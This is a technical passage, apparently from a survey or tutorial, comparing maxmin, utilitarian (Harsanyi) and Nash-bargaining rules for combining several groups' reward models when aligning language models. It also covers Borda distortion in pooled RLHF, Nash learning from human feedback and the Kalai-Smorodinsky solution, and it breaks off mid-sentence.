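Maximizing the lowest reward can mean two things. A developer can average each stakeholder's reward over the policy's responses and then take the minimum, or, as reward model ensembles do, take the minimum for each response before averaging. If two responses give two stakeholders rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), choosing between them with equal probability scores 0.5 under the first method, which is the best possible score, but 0 under the second.

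A developer can also average over the responses to each prompt, take the minimum for that prompt, and then average over prompts. For any policy the three versions always fall in the same order:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\min_i r_i(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_i \mathbb{E}_y\, r_i(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \min_i \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

Chakraborty and colleagues use the version on the right, as does *Projection Optimization* when it defines the maxmin value. The duality argument above applies to that version and gives one set of weights for all prompts. Taking the minimum for each prompt would give every prompt its own weights. Taking it for each response is the easiest to implement, because it turns the groups' rewards into a single reward, $\min_i r_i(x,y)$, which a developer can feed directly into the standard pipeline. An engineer who scores each sampled answer by its lowest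 reward is using this last version, perhaps unintentionally.

The choice changes which answers people receive. If we add a third response worth (0.3, 0.3) to the two above and apply no penalty, taking the minimum for each response means always giving the third one. An even lottery between the other two would give each group 0.5 on average, but always giving the third response ensures that no one gets an answer worth nothing to them.

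Averaging over prompts permits trades between topics. Suppose half of all prompts are about medicine and offer a choice between (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), and half are about cooking and offer a choice between (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The version on the right, which averages before taking the minimum, favors group 1 on medicine and group 2 on cooking, so the average rewards are (0.5, 0.5). If the minimum applies to each prompt, the model gives the (0.4, 0.4) answer every time. The trade is attractive if each group cares mostly about its own topic, but the reward models already include how much they care. Group 2 still gets medical answers that are worth nothing to it, and a good average does little for a member who needed one of those answers.

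Philosophers disagree about lotteries for similar reasons. Sen recounts Peter Diamond's argument that a fair process of allocation can matter as well as the outcome, which supports giving each group an equal chance. Rawls warns against requiring every transaction to be just in isolation, and judges institutions by the prospects they give people over a whole life. Both points support averaging first when the same people use a model hundreds of times and no single answer matters much. They are weaker reasons for averaging first when a whole group reads a reply together, or when someone asks a question only once.

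## The case for maximizing the sum of rewards

The maxmin rule ranks a coin flip between responses worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) above either response alone, while the utilitarian rule ranks all three equally. This equal ranking may seem callous to anyone who sympathizes with the group that would lose outright. Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that it follows from principles most people already accept, and that these principles lead to the sum.

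Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill recommended adding up people's happiness long before Harsanyi gave two reasons for doing so. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that neither Bentham nor Mill gave much of a reason for adding happiness rather than combining it in some other way.

### The impartial observer

In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, Harsanyi (1953) starts from the idea that an impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone the decision affects, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The better option is the one this observer would prefer.

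The argument needs two more premises, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) set out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The observer follows expected utility theory, so they value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. And if the observer knew which person they would be, they would prefer whatever that person prefers. With $n$ people, the observer then values a policy at

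$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(\pi)$$

where $u_i(\pi)$ is person $i$'s expected utility. For a fixed population, this average ranks policies exactly as the sum does.

In the running example, an observer with an even chance of being a specialist or a newcomer values A at 5.5, B at 5 and C at 4, and so chooses A. The choice depends on each group's share of users. If 80% were newcomers, the values would be 2.8, 3.8 and 4, and the observer would choose C, as the maxmin rule does. Rawls also asks what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but Greaves notes that Rawls has them use maximin, while Harsanyi has them use standard decision theory.

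### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reaches a similar conclusion without the imaginary observer. In the version that Greaves and most recent writers use, the theorem has three premises:

1. Each group's ranking of the options satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking satisfies them too.
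3. If every group finds one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if some group also finds it better, it is better overall. (This is the ex ante Pareto principle. "Ex ante" means that it applies to gambles before anyone knows how they turn out.)

The overall ranking is therefore a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, with a positive weight for each group. The theorem suits language models well because their policies are lotteries over responses. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* as their reason for considering only weighted sums.

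Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an intuitive proof, which goes as follows for two groups. Put each group's utility on a scale from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Let $W(a,b)$ be the overall value of an outcome worth $a$ to group 1 and $b$ to group 2, with $W(0,0) = 0$. Now compare two coin flips. The first leads to $(a,b)$ or $(0,0)$, and the second to $(a,0)$ or $(0,b)$. In both, group 1 has an even chance of $a$ and otherwise gets 0, and group 2 has an even chance of $b$ and otherwise gets 0. Neither group has any reason to prefer one flip to the other, so the third premise makes them equally good overall. By the second premise,

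$$\tfrac12 W(a,b) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,b)$$

and therefore $W(a,b) = W(a,0) + W(0,b)$.

For group 1, getting $a$ for certain is as good as a gamble that pays 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise. Group 2 gets 0 either way, so the two are equally good overall, which means that $W(a,0) = a\,W(1,0)$. The same reasoning applies to group 2. Writing $w_1$ for $W(1,0)$ and $w_2$ for $W(0,1)$,

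$$W(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

This proof assumes that the groups' outcomes can be recombined freely, which is seldom possible when they share a single response. Nothing in the running example, for instance, gives the specialists 10 and the newcomers 4. The theorem also holds without that assumption, but the proof is harder and more than one set of weights may be suitable.

The theorem does not determine the weights. In the running example, A has the highest weighted sum if a newcomer's point counts for less than 1.5 times as much as a specialist's, B if it counts for between 1.5 and 3 times as much, and C if it counts for more. A developer who wants C can therefore choose weights that favor it and still satisfy all three premises. But they can't let the weights change with the available responses, as the least favorable weights behind the maxmin policy do. Equal weights require a further principle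 of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. They also require a common scale for the groups' rewards, since multiplying one group's rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten.

The original theorem applies to a single set of individual preferences, so it leaves open whether the weights should stay the same when preferences change. Mongin (1994) proves a counterpart for rules that cover many possible sets of preferences. He argues that this answers one of Sen's major objections, though several questions of interpretation remain.

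The sum is also simpler to implement. With fixed weights, a developer can add the reward models together once and run the standard pipeline, instead of finding the group with the lowest reward after every update.

### The premise that maxmin violates

The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third never changes which of the two is better. If they are equally good, they must stay equally good.

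The maxmin rule ranks (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, since the lowest reward is 0 in both. If each is replaced by a coin flip between itself and (0, 1), the first has a lowest expected reward of 0.5, while the second is still (0, 1), with a lowest reward of 0. Maxmin now strictly prefers the first, so it violates independence and therefore the theorem's second premise.

Taking the minimum for each response separately avoids this violation, because the coin flip then scores 0 like the other options. But this version violates the Pareto principle, because it prefers a guaranteed (0.3, 0.3) to a coin flip that both groups would rather have. No version of maxmin can satisfy all the premises, because maxmin is not a weighted sum.

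### Fair lotteries

A defender of maxmin can reply that the axiom is at fault. In 1967, Diamond objected to Harsanyi on this point, arguing for fair procedures. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Under expected utility theory, giving it to the first person is as good as tossing a coin for it, yet the coin toss seems fairer because it gives the second person a chance. On this view, maxmin is right to prefer the coin toss.

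Grant, Kajii and colleagues trace the disagreement between Harsanyi and Diamond to an assumption in the observer argument. An observer who doesn't know which of two people they will be has a 50% chance of getting the good, whether it goes to the first person outright or a coin decides. In the first case the observer is uncertain about who they will be, while in the second the outcome itself is uncertain and both people share the risk. Requiring the observer to be indifferent between these kinds of uncertainty leads to Harsanyi's utilitarianism, but it also forces the observer to ignore fairness. Someone who agrees with Diamond should therefore reject this requirement.

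A utilitarian can instead count fairness as part of the outcome. If losing without having had a chance is worse than losing a fair draw, the two losses should have different utilities, and the sum will favor the coin toss without violating any axiom. This works in principle, but an ordinary reward model scores the text of a response and has no information about how it was selected. Preferring the toss for its own sake would also, oddly, justify a second toss after the coin has landed on (1, 0), because the reason for preferring a toss to (1, 0) still applies.

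Over hundreds of similar questions, mixing the responses is nearly certain to give each group about half of what it wants. The issue then becomes whether equal totals are better than unequal ones, rather than whether each group gets a fair chance.

Rejecting the axioms may not be enough to avoid the conclusion. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives an additive rule from weak dominance principles, one for risky states and one for individuals, without assuming expected utility theory for either society or individuals.

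Greaves lists objections to the Pareto principle, including one by Mongin and d'Aspremont, who hold that people are the final authority on their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. This matters for preference data because annotators sometimes choose an answer only because they wrongly think it is accurate. If they all made that mistake, a rule that respects every unanimous preference would still favor the answer they chose.

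### Is it a sum of welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark argue that, even if the theorem is sound, its utilities may not measure how well off anyone is. These utilities are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which represent preferences between gambles. For example, an outcome has a utility of 0.7 for someone who is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst.

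Suppose a person with well-being $w$ has utility $\sqrt{w}$ because they dislike taking risks with their well-being. Two people could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other none. The total well-being is the same, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Maximizing the sum of utilities then gives extra weight to the worse-off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem ties attitudes to inequality to attitudes to risk, and that it yields utilitarianism only if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being. The theorem still doesn't support maxmin, because prioritarians add up a score for each person, so a large enough gain to the better-off can outweigh a small loss to the worst-off.

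Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being had a precise scale to begin with, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". People can agree that one life is better than another without having settled what would make one improvement twice as large as another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her analogy that the question of whether one box is twice the size of another has no clear answer until someone specifies length, surface area or volume. Preferences between gambles provide one way to fix the scale of well-being, but there are others, such as counting the just-noticeable improvements between two experiences.

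The gap is wider for reward models than Sen and Weymark's objection suggests, because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't use gambles. It infers the size of a reward difference from how consistently people choose one response over the other, which is more like counting noticeable differences. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding such rewards only if they also predict choices between gambles. For example, a group would have to be indifferent between a given response and a coin flip between one with two more points of reward and one with two fewer. The standard pipeline doesn't test this because annotators compare only individual responses.

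### What a pooled reward model maximizes

A developer who wants to maximize the sum can't rely on ordinary training with one pooled reward model. The pooled model ranks options by Borda score, which can reverse the sum's ranking, as the earlier 80/20 example showed.

The Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

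Halpern and colleagues present the theorem behind this. With unlimited comparisons, and a reward model that can give every response any score, the pooled rewards $r^*$ rank responses exactly by their Borda scores. The proof sets the derivative of the training loss to zero, which gives

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side rises with $r^*(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

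Applying the formula to the running example, with equal groups and every pair compared equally often, gives these results:

| Response | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 53.6% | 52.2% | 52.9% | **5.5** |
| B | 46.4% | – | 61.1% | **53.7%** | 5 |
| C | 47.8% | 38.9% | – | 43.3% | 4 |

A has the highest total reward and beats each of the others head to head, but the pooled reward model ranks B first because the logistic curve flattens out for large differences in reward. Specialists prefer B to C by three points and A to C by six, but this raises the share who choose the option they prefer only from 95% to nearly 100%. Newcomers prefer C to both, but they choose B over C 27% of the time and A over C only 5% of the time. The pooled model therefore reflects most of what newcomers gain from having B instead of A,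 and very little of what specialists lose.

The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data. Without C, A would come first. Halpern and colleagues show that near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because several paraphrases of one answer count as several rivals. They add that many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. This ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, so A would come first here.

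Some defend Borda's rule because it favors responses that most people find acceptable over polarizing ones, while critics complain that it rewards blandness. It is a different objective from the sum of rewards.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain the distortion by how much weight each user gets. If the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled model's preferences are a weighted average of the users' preferences, and each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone evenly torn between two responses has a variance of 0.25, while someone who picks one of them 95% of the time has a variance of about 0.05. People with strong preferences therefore count for less. In their counterpart to the earlier example, 70% of users prefer an option by one point and the other 30% oppose it. The pooled model favors that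 option however strongly the minority objects, so there is no limit to the total loss.

### How much total reward can be lost

A better way of processing the same data cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose 20% of users value response Y at 5 points and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value Y at 0 and everything else at half a point. Y's average reward is 1, and every other response's is 0.4. But Y and the other responses each win almost exactly 50% of their comparisons. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look the same as if everybody had chosen at random, and no method can identify Y.

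Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad such losses can get. They put every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$. The parameter $\eta$, called the inverse temperature, determines how consistently people choose. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$, which here stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio

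$$\frac{\text{highest achievable average reward}}{\text{average reward the method achieves}}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the policy with the highest sum. With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The example with Y has $\eta = 5$ and a ratio of 2.5, just below the limit of 2.53.

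For the pooled pipeline without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$, and that for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$. Its worst case therefore grows somewhere between linearly and quadratically:

| $\eta$ | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If people choose fairly inconsistently, pooled training cannot do much worse than the best method. The gap between the two widens when people have strong preferences and choose accordingly, because the logistic curve is flattest at the extremes.

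### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, the game between two policies mentioned earlier, attains the best possible guarantee. Instead of scoring each response, it models the probability $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ that people prefer one policy's response to another's, and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

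Developers approximate the solution through self-play, training the policy against opponents built from its earlier versions. A KL penalty on both players keeps them near the reference model and makes the equilibrium unique.

If some response beats every other head to head, the unpenalized method always chooses it. In the running example, that response is A, which is also the utilitarian choice. Sometimes no such response exists, even though each person's preferences are consistent. A majority may prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A single reward score cannot represent such a cycle, and Nash learning handles it by randomizing among the three.

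The proof of its guarantee is short. Both players have the same options, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average reward. Gölz and colleagues then bound the logistic curve by straight lines, which shows that

$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4}\Big(U(\pi) - \frac{U(\pi^*)}{D(\eta)}\Big)$$

where $U$ is average reward. If the left-hand side is at least zero, $U(\pi)$ must be at least $U(\pi^*)/D(\eta)$. A Borda winner only has to do well against an average rival, so the proof for pooled training needs the straight-line bound twice, and the factor comes out squared.

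Even the best possible guarantee allows large losses. It weakens in proportion to $\eta$, and it covers only the average over the whole population, so one group may get far less. When there are only two responses, Nash learning picks the one that wins more comparisons, so it makes the same mistake as the pooled model in the 70/30 example.

### Is ordinary training good enough?

Pooled training has a much worse worst case when there is a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of pooled training can then grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without bound if developers sample correlated pairs of responses for comparison. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy within the limit.

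The exponential result depends on an unusual dataset. In an example with $\eta = 10$ and three responses, nearly everyone values X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, but one person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. Z appears in the comparisons 30,000 times as often as X or Y, so the pooled scores of X and Y depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z. Both nearly always lose, but Y wins slightly more often because of the few people who prefer it, about 0.025% of the time against 0.022% for X. The reference model produces X and Y equally often and almost never produces Z, so the policy can't move far toward Z and has to select X or Y. It selects Y, which gives an average reward 500 times lower than X would.

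In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference model produces. They analyze a version of RLHF that clips the learned rewards. In a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion is roughly proportional to $\eta B$, where $B$ is a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch, so making the mismatch ten times larger adds only about 2.3 to $B$. If there is no mismatch, the distortion grows linearly with $\eta$, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. These results are why the paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

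The assumption is reasonable when a developer samples the compared responses from the reference model, as the textbook pipeline does, but less safe when the developer reuses comparisons of another model's responses. "Decent" refers to the growth rate of the worst case, and pooled training can still rank B above A in the running example, where the mismatch has no effect.

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator replaces the usual training loss with one that counts only how often the reward model disagrees with people's choices, so one response ranks above another if more than half of users choose it. This recovers the ranking by average reward whenever users' rewards are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that symmetry, users split evenly between two responses with the same average reward, and more than half choose the one with the higher average when the averages differ.

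Two groups of equal size always satisfy the symmetry condition, so the sign estimator ranks A, B and C correctly in the running example. The 70/30 population is not symmetric, so the estimator fails there, as the pooled model does. Aouad and colleagues also tested the estimator on simulated users modelled on real people, without imposing symmetry. It reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true preference directions from 63 to 41 degrees. This is a useful gain from changing only the loss function, though 41 degrees is still a large error.

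These methods all use comparisons with no record of who made them. A developer who has a separate reward model for each group can add up the rewards directly, so the failures of pooled training are not an argument against the sum. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the optimal policy, although methods that skip the reward model can do this only by using data inefficiently. Less feedback may be enough, because according to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can identify the mix of preferences in a population under mild structural conditions. A developer who knows that mix can optimize the sum or any other rule.

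## The case for Nash bargaining

Multiplying one group's rewards by ten can change which policy has the highest sum and which group has the lowest reward. It doesn't change which policy the Nash rule chooses, as long as the group's fallback is also multiplied by ten, because every policy's product becomes ten times larger. This is useful when nobody knows whether a point means the same to specialists as to newcomers. John Nash proved in 1950 that maximizing the product is the only solution that has this property and three other plausible ones.

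### Nash's problem and axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate in several ways or not at all. Both are fully rational, know each other's tastes and bargain equally well. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack have nine items between them and no money. The trade with the highest product of gains gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. In this trade, Bill gives up his ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

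In general, the problem consists of a disagreement point and a set of feasible payoffs. The set includes every lottery over the available agreements, which makes it convex, and at least one agreement must benefit both people. A solution picks one payoff for each person in every such problem. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, lists the axioms in their modern form:

1. Pareto optimality: no feasible agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
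2. Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they get the same payoff.
3. Invariance to rescaling: multiplying someone's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes that person's payoff in the solution in the same way. The agreement itself stays the same.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, it remains the choice.

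Nash doesn't list rescaling separately, because von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have no natural unit. For independence of irrelevant alternatives, Nash argues that two people who would settle on a certain bargain should be willing to rule out other bargains in advance. (This is not the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which the Nash rule violates. Like maxmin, it strictly prefers a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to either one.)

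### Why the axioms lead to the product

The proof is easiest to follow with the running example, where the reference model is the fallback and B has the highest product.

First, we divide the specialists' rewards by 7 and the newcomers' by 3. B is now worth (1, 1), A about (1.43, 0.33) and C about (0.57, 1.33). B still has the highest product, which is now 1.

Next, check that no feasible pair of rewards adds up to more than 2. Suppose that some pair $(x_1, x_2)$ added up to $2 + \varepsilon$. A lottery that gave this pair with a small probability $t$, and B otherwise, would have a product of

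$$\big(1 + t(x_1 - 1)\big)\big(1 + t(x_2 - 1)\big) = 1 + t\varepsilon + t^2(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$$

which is above 1 when $t$ is small enough. But B has the highest product, so no such pair exists.

If every non-negative pair with a sum of at most 2 were available, the options would form a triangle that is unchanged when the groups swap places, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1). The real options all lie in this triangle and include (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires (1, 1) there too. Undoing the rescaling gives (7, 3), which is B. The same proof works for $n$ groups, with a maximum sum of $n$ instead of 2.

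If the symmetry axiom is dropped, the remaining axioms also allow each gain to have its own exponent. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, interprets the exponents as bargaining power, but a developer could set them to population shares. If 80% of users were newcomers, the rule would maximize $V_1^{0.2}\,V_2^{0.8}$ and choose C.

Models of negotiation also lead to the Nash solution. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derives it both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation process. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts the other's proposal. As they become more patient, the result approaches the Nash solution.

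It's less clear that a rule that accurately predicts how people bargain is also fair to them. In another of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is $1 - t$ and the candidate's is $t$, so the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate dislikes risk, so that its payoff is $\sqrt{t}$, the tariff drops to 1/3. A cautious negotiator may well get a worse deal, but that is a poor reason for an arbitrator to recommend one. A developer who applies the rule is acting as an arbitrator, because groups of users never negotiate over a policy.

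### The weights behind the product

The second step of the proof shows that B also has the highest weighted sum when each group's weight is one divided by its gain at B:

| Response | Specialists' gain × 1/7 | Newcomers' gain × 1/3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.43 | 0.33 | 1.76 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** |
| C | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.90 |

With these weights, the rule compares percentage changes. Moving from B to A raises the specialists' gain by 43% but cuts the newcomers' by 67%. Moving from B to C raises the newcomers' gain by 33% and cuts the specialists' by 43%. For any number of groups, if $\pi^*$ is the Nash policy and $\pi$ is any other feasible policy, then

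$$\sum_i \frac{V_i(\pi) - d_i}{V_i(\pi^*) - d_i} \le n$$

This condition also guarantees each group a minimum gain. If $\pi$ leaves nobody below the fallback, every term is at least zero, so no term can exceed $n$. Each group therefore gets at least $1/n$ of the gain it would get from $\pi$, even if $\pi$ is its favourite among such policies. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for the comparison with the maxmin policy and show that no stronger guarantee of this kind is possible. The guaranteed share is substantial with two groups, at one half, but offers little protection with a hundred, when it falls to 1%.

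The weights also suggest a training method. A developer can maximize the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which ranks policies as the product does and whose gradient is

$$\sum_i \frac{\nabla V_i(\pi)}{V_i(\pi) - d_i}$$

The gradient of the log of the Nash product is the gradient of a weighted sum whose weights change during training. A group with a small gain has a large weight, which shrinks as its gain grows. But if the fallback is the reference model, every gain is zero when training starts and the weights are undefined. The developer first has to find a policy that benefits every group, perhaps by training briefly on an ordinary sum.

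### Kaneko and Nakamura's welfare function

In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura justified the Nash product without referring to bargaining. Their theorem gives a ranking of all the outcomes, while Nash's gives one outcome from each set of options. They measured welfare from an origin, a state about as bad as anyone can imagine, instead of from what people would get without an agreement.

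Mandal and Gan adapt their axioms to policies with several reward functions. Every reward is between 0 and 1, so zero is the origin. Three of the four axioms are Pareto optimality, anonymity (it doesn't matter which group is which) and a continuity condition. The fourth, the ratio axiom, requires that the comparison between two policies depend only on the ratio of each group's rewards under the two. Together, the four axioms imply that policies must be ranked by the product of the groups' rewards.

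The case of two groups with positive rewards shows why. By anonymity, $(k, 1)$ and $(1, k)$ are equally good. Moving from the first to the second divides group 1's reward by $k$ and multiplies group 2's by $k$. Because only ratios matter, the same change leaves any other profile equally good. Every profile $(a, b)$ is therefore as good as $(\sqrt{ab}, \sqrt{ab})$, so by Pareto optimality, of any two profiles, the one with the larger product is better.

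This argument depends mostly on the ratio axiom, which a utilitarian has good reason to reject. Under it, raising a group's reward from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, although the second gain is forty times larger. The axiom is easier to accept if nobody can compare the sizes of different groups' gains, because ratios don't depend on units. But they do depend on where zero is, so the developer still has to choose a zero point.

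### What happens without an agreement?

A company training a language model doesn't need its users' unanimous consent, so it has to decide what "no agreement" would mean. The choice can change the result considerably. In the running example, three possible fallbacks lead to three different policies:

| Disagreement point | Fallback rewards | Nash policy | Resulting rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (0, 0) | B | (7, 3) |
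| Coin flip between the groups' favourites | (7, 2.5) | A 12.5%, B 87.5% | (7.375, 2.75) |
| No model at all, if this is 17 points worse for both groups | (−17, −17) | A | (10, 1) |

The reference model is the most practical option. The developer already has it and can score its responses with every group's reward model. It also lets the developer promise that preference training will leave no group worse off on average.

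But the reference model's quality for different groups may be accidental. Suppose it had been worth 4 points to the specialists, with A, B and C unchanged. The Nash policy would then give A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, for average rewards of 7.75 to the specialists and 2.5 to the newcomers. The specialists would get more than before, and the newcomers less, because the original training data happened to suit the specialists. This is close to Rawls's objection to shares based on threat advantage. The developer also has some control over the fallback, because it chooses the example answers used to train the reference model.

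A lottery over the groups' favourite policies treats their claims more equally, because each group has the same chance of deciding for everyone if they cannot agree. The reference model's quality no longer matters directly, though it still affects the favourite policies if training includes a KL penalty. However, the developer has to train a separate policy for each group, which may be expensive.

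A more serious problem is that a group can benefit from liking something that harms others. Suppose there were a fourth response, worth 10.1 to the specialists and −20 to the newcomers. It would become the specialists' favourite, and the lottery would be worth (7.05, −8). The Nash policy would then be A, with rewards of (10, 1). The specialists only slightly prefer the harmful response to A, but including it in the lottery moves the outcome far in their favour.

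Disagreement most literally means having no model at all, but reward models can't measure that outcome because they score responses, and a model that doesn't exist gives none. The score of a refusal to answer is a poor substitute, since someone without the model could use another one, consult a book or ask a friend. People with good alternatives would have higher fallbacks, and therefore more influence, than people who depended on the model. If having no model were very bad for every group, differences between policies would be small compared with the gain from having any model. The Nash product would then rank policies almost as the sum does, which is why Nash bargaining picks A in the last row.

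Sometimes no policy benefits every group. If non-deployment were the fallback, a group that wants no model released would veto every policy. Two groups with exactly opposite preferences also can't both improve on the reference model. Nash excludes such cases, in which the rule can fail to favor a better policy over the reference model. Suppose the reference model were already worth 10 points to the specialists and nothing to the newcomers. A would give them gains of 0 and 1, respectively, so the product of the gains would be zero, as it is for the reference model. The rule would therefore rank the two equally, even though A is better for the newcomers and no worse for the specialists.

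When some groups cannot gain over their fallback, a developer can hold them at it and multiply only the gains of the rest. Dropping the requirement that no group falls below its fallback would not work, because two losses multiply to a positive number. With two groups, a policy that left them 2 and 3 points worse off would score 6.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most controversial of Nash's axioms. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different solution from different axioms. It chooses the best policy that gives both groups the same fraction of their largest possible gains, where a group's largest possible gain is the most it could gain without leaving anyone below the fallback.

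In the running example, the largest gains are 10 for the specialists and 4 for the newcomers. The solution uses A about 6% of the time and B otherwise, which gives the specialists a reward of about 7.19 and the newcomers about 2.88. Each group gets 72% of its largest gain. B alone would give the specialists 70% and the newcomers 75%, so the two solutions are close in this case.

The replacement axiom is monotonicity. If new options become available and neither group's largest possible gain changes, neither group should end up worse off. The Nash rule violates this. Adding a response D worth (10, 2.5) leaves the largest gains at 10 and 4, but D has a product of 25, so the Nash rule switches from B to D and the newcomers drop from 3 points to 2.5. This happens even though a coin flip between C and D would give (7, 3.25), which is no worse than B for the specialists and better for the newcomers.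 Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution moves to about (7.69, 3.08), an improvement for both groups.

Their uniqueness proof is similar to Nash's but works in the opposite direction. Nash puts the real options inside a larger symmetric set, then removes those that aren't available. In Kıbrıs's presentation, Kalai and Smorodinsky start with a smaller symmetric set that contains their solution, then add the remaining options. Monotonicity ensures that nobody loses as the set grows, and Pareto optimality rules out a further gain for one group without a loss for another.

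Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is monotonic, but it depends on options that nobody would choose as a compromise. Suppose we added a response worth (14, 0) to the original three. The Nash rule would still choose B, but their solution would move to (8.4, 2.4) because the specialists' largest possible gain would now be 14. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that no standard solution can satisfy both independence and monotonicity.

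Each axiom matters to a developer in a different situation. It would be odd for the policy to change when a company removes unsafe responses that the policy never gives. If a better base model makes new responses possible, the company would have trouble explaining to newcomers why they are worse off. The Nash rule has the practical advantage of not needing an accurate estimate of the most each group could get. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution does need one, and it is hard to obtain because a policy trained to maximize one reward model is especially likely to exploit that model's errors.

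### Learning the Nash policy from limited data

So far the rewards have been known exactly. Zhong and colleagues analyze how close a developer can get to the best product when the rewards are estimated from a finite set of comparisons. Their method, pessimistic Nash welfare, is a cautious version of the earlier Nash rule that scores each policy by the lowest geometric mean any plausible reward functions would give it. This protects against responses that look good only because there is little data about them.

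The method fits all the groups' reward functions together, so that each group's estimate uses all the comparisons to learn which features of a response matter. Each reward is a linear function of $p$ known features, plus the fixed constant that keeps rewards positive and can affect which policy wins. The groups may weigh the features differently, but sharing data this way depends on the assumption that all their weightings are combinations of the same $k$ patterns, with $k$ much smaller than $p$.

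With $n$ groups and $m$ comparisons from each, the shortfall from the best geometric mean is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than a constant times

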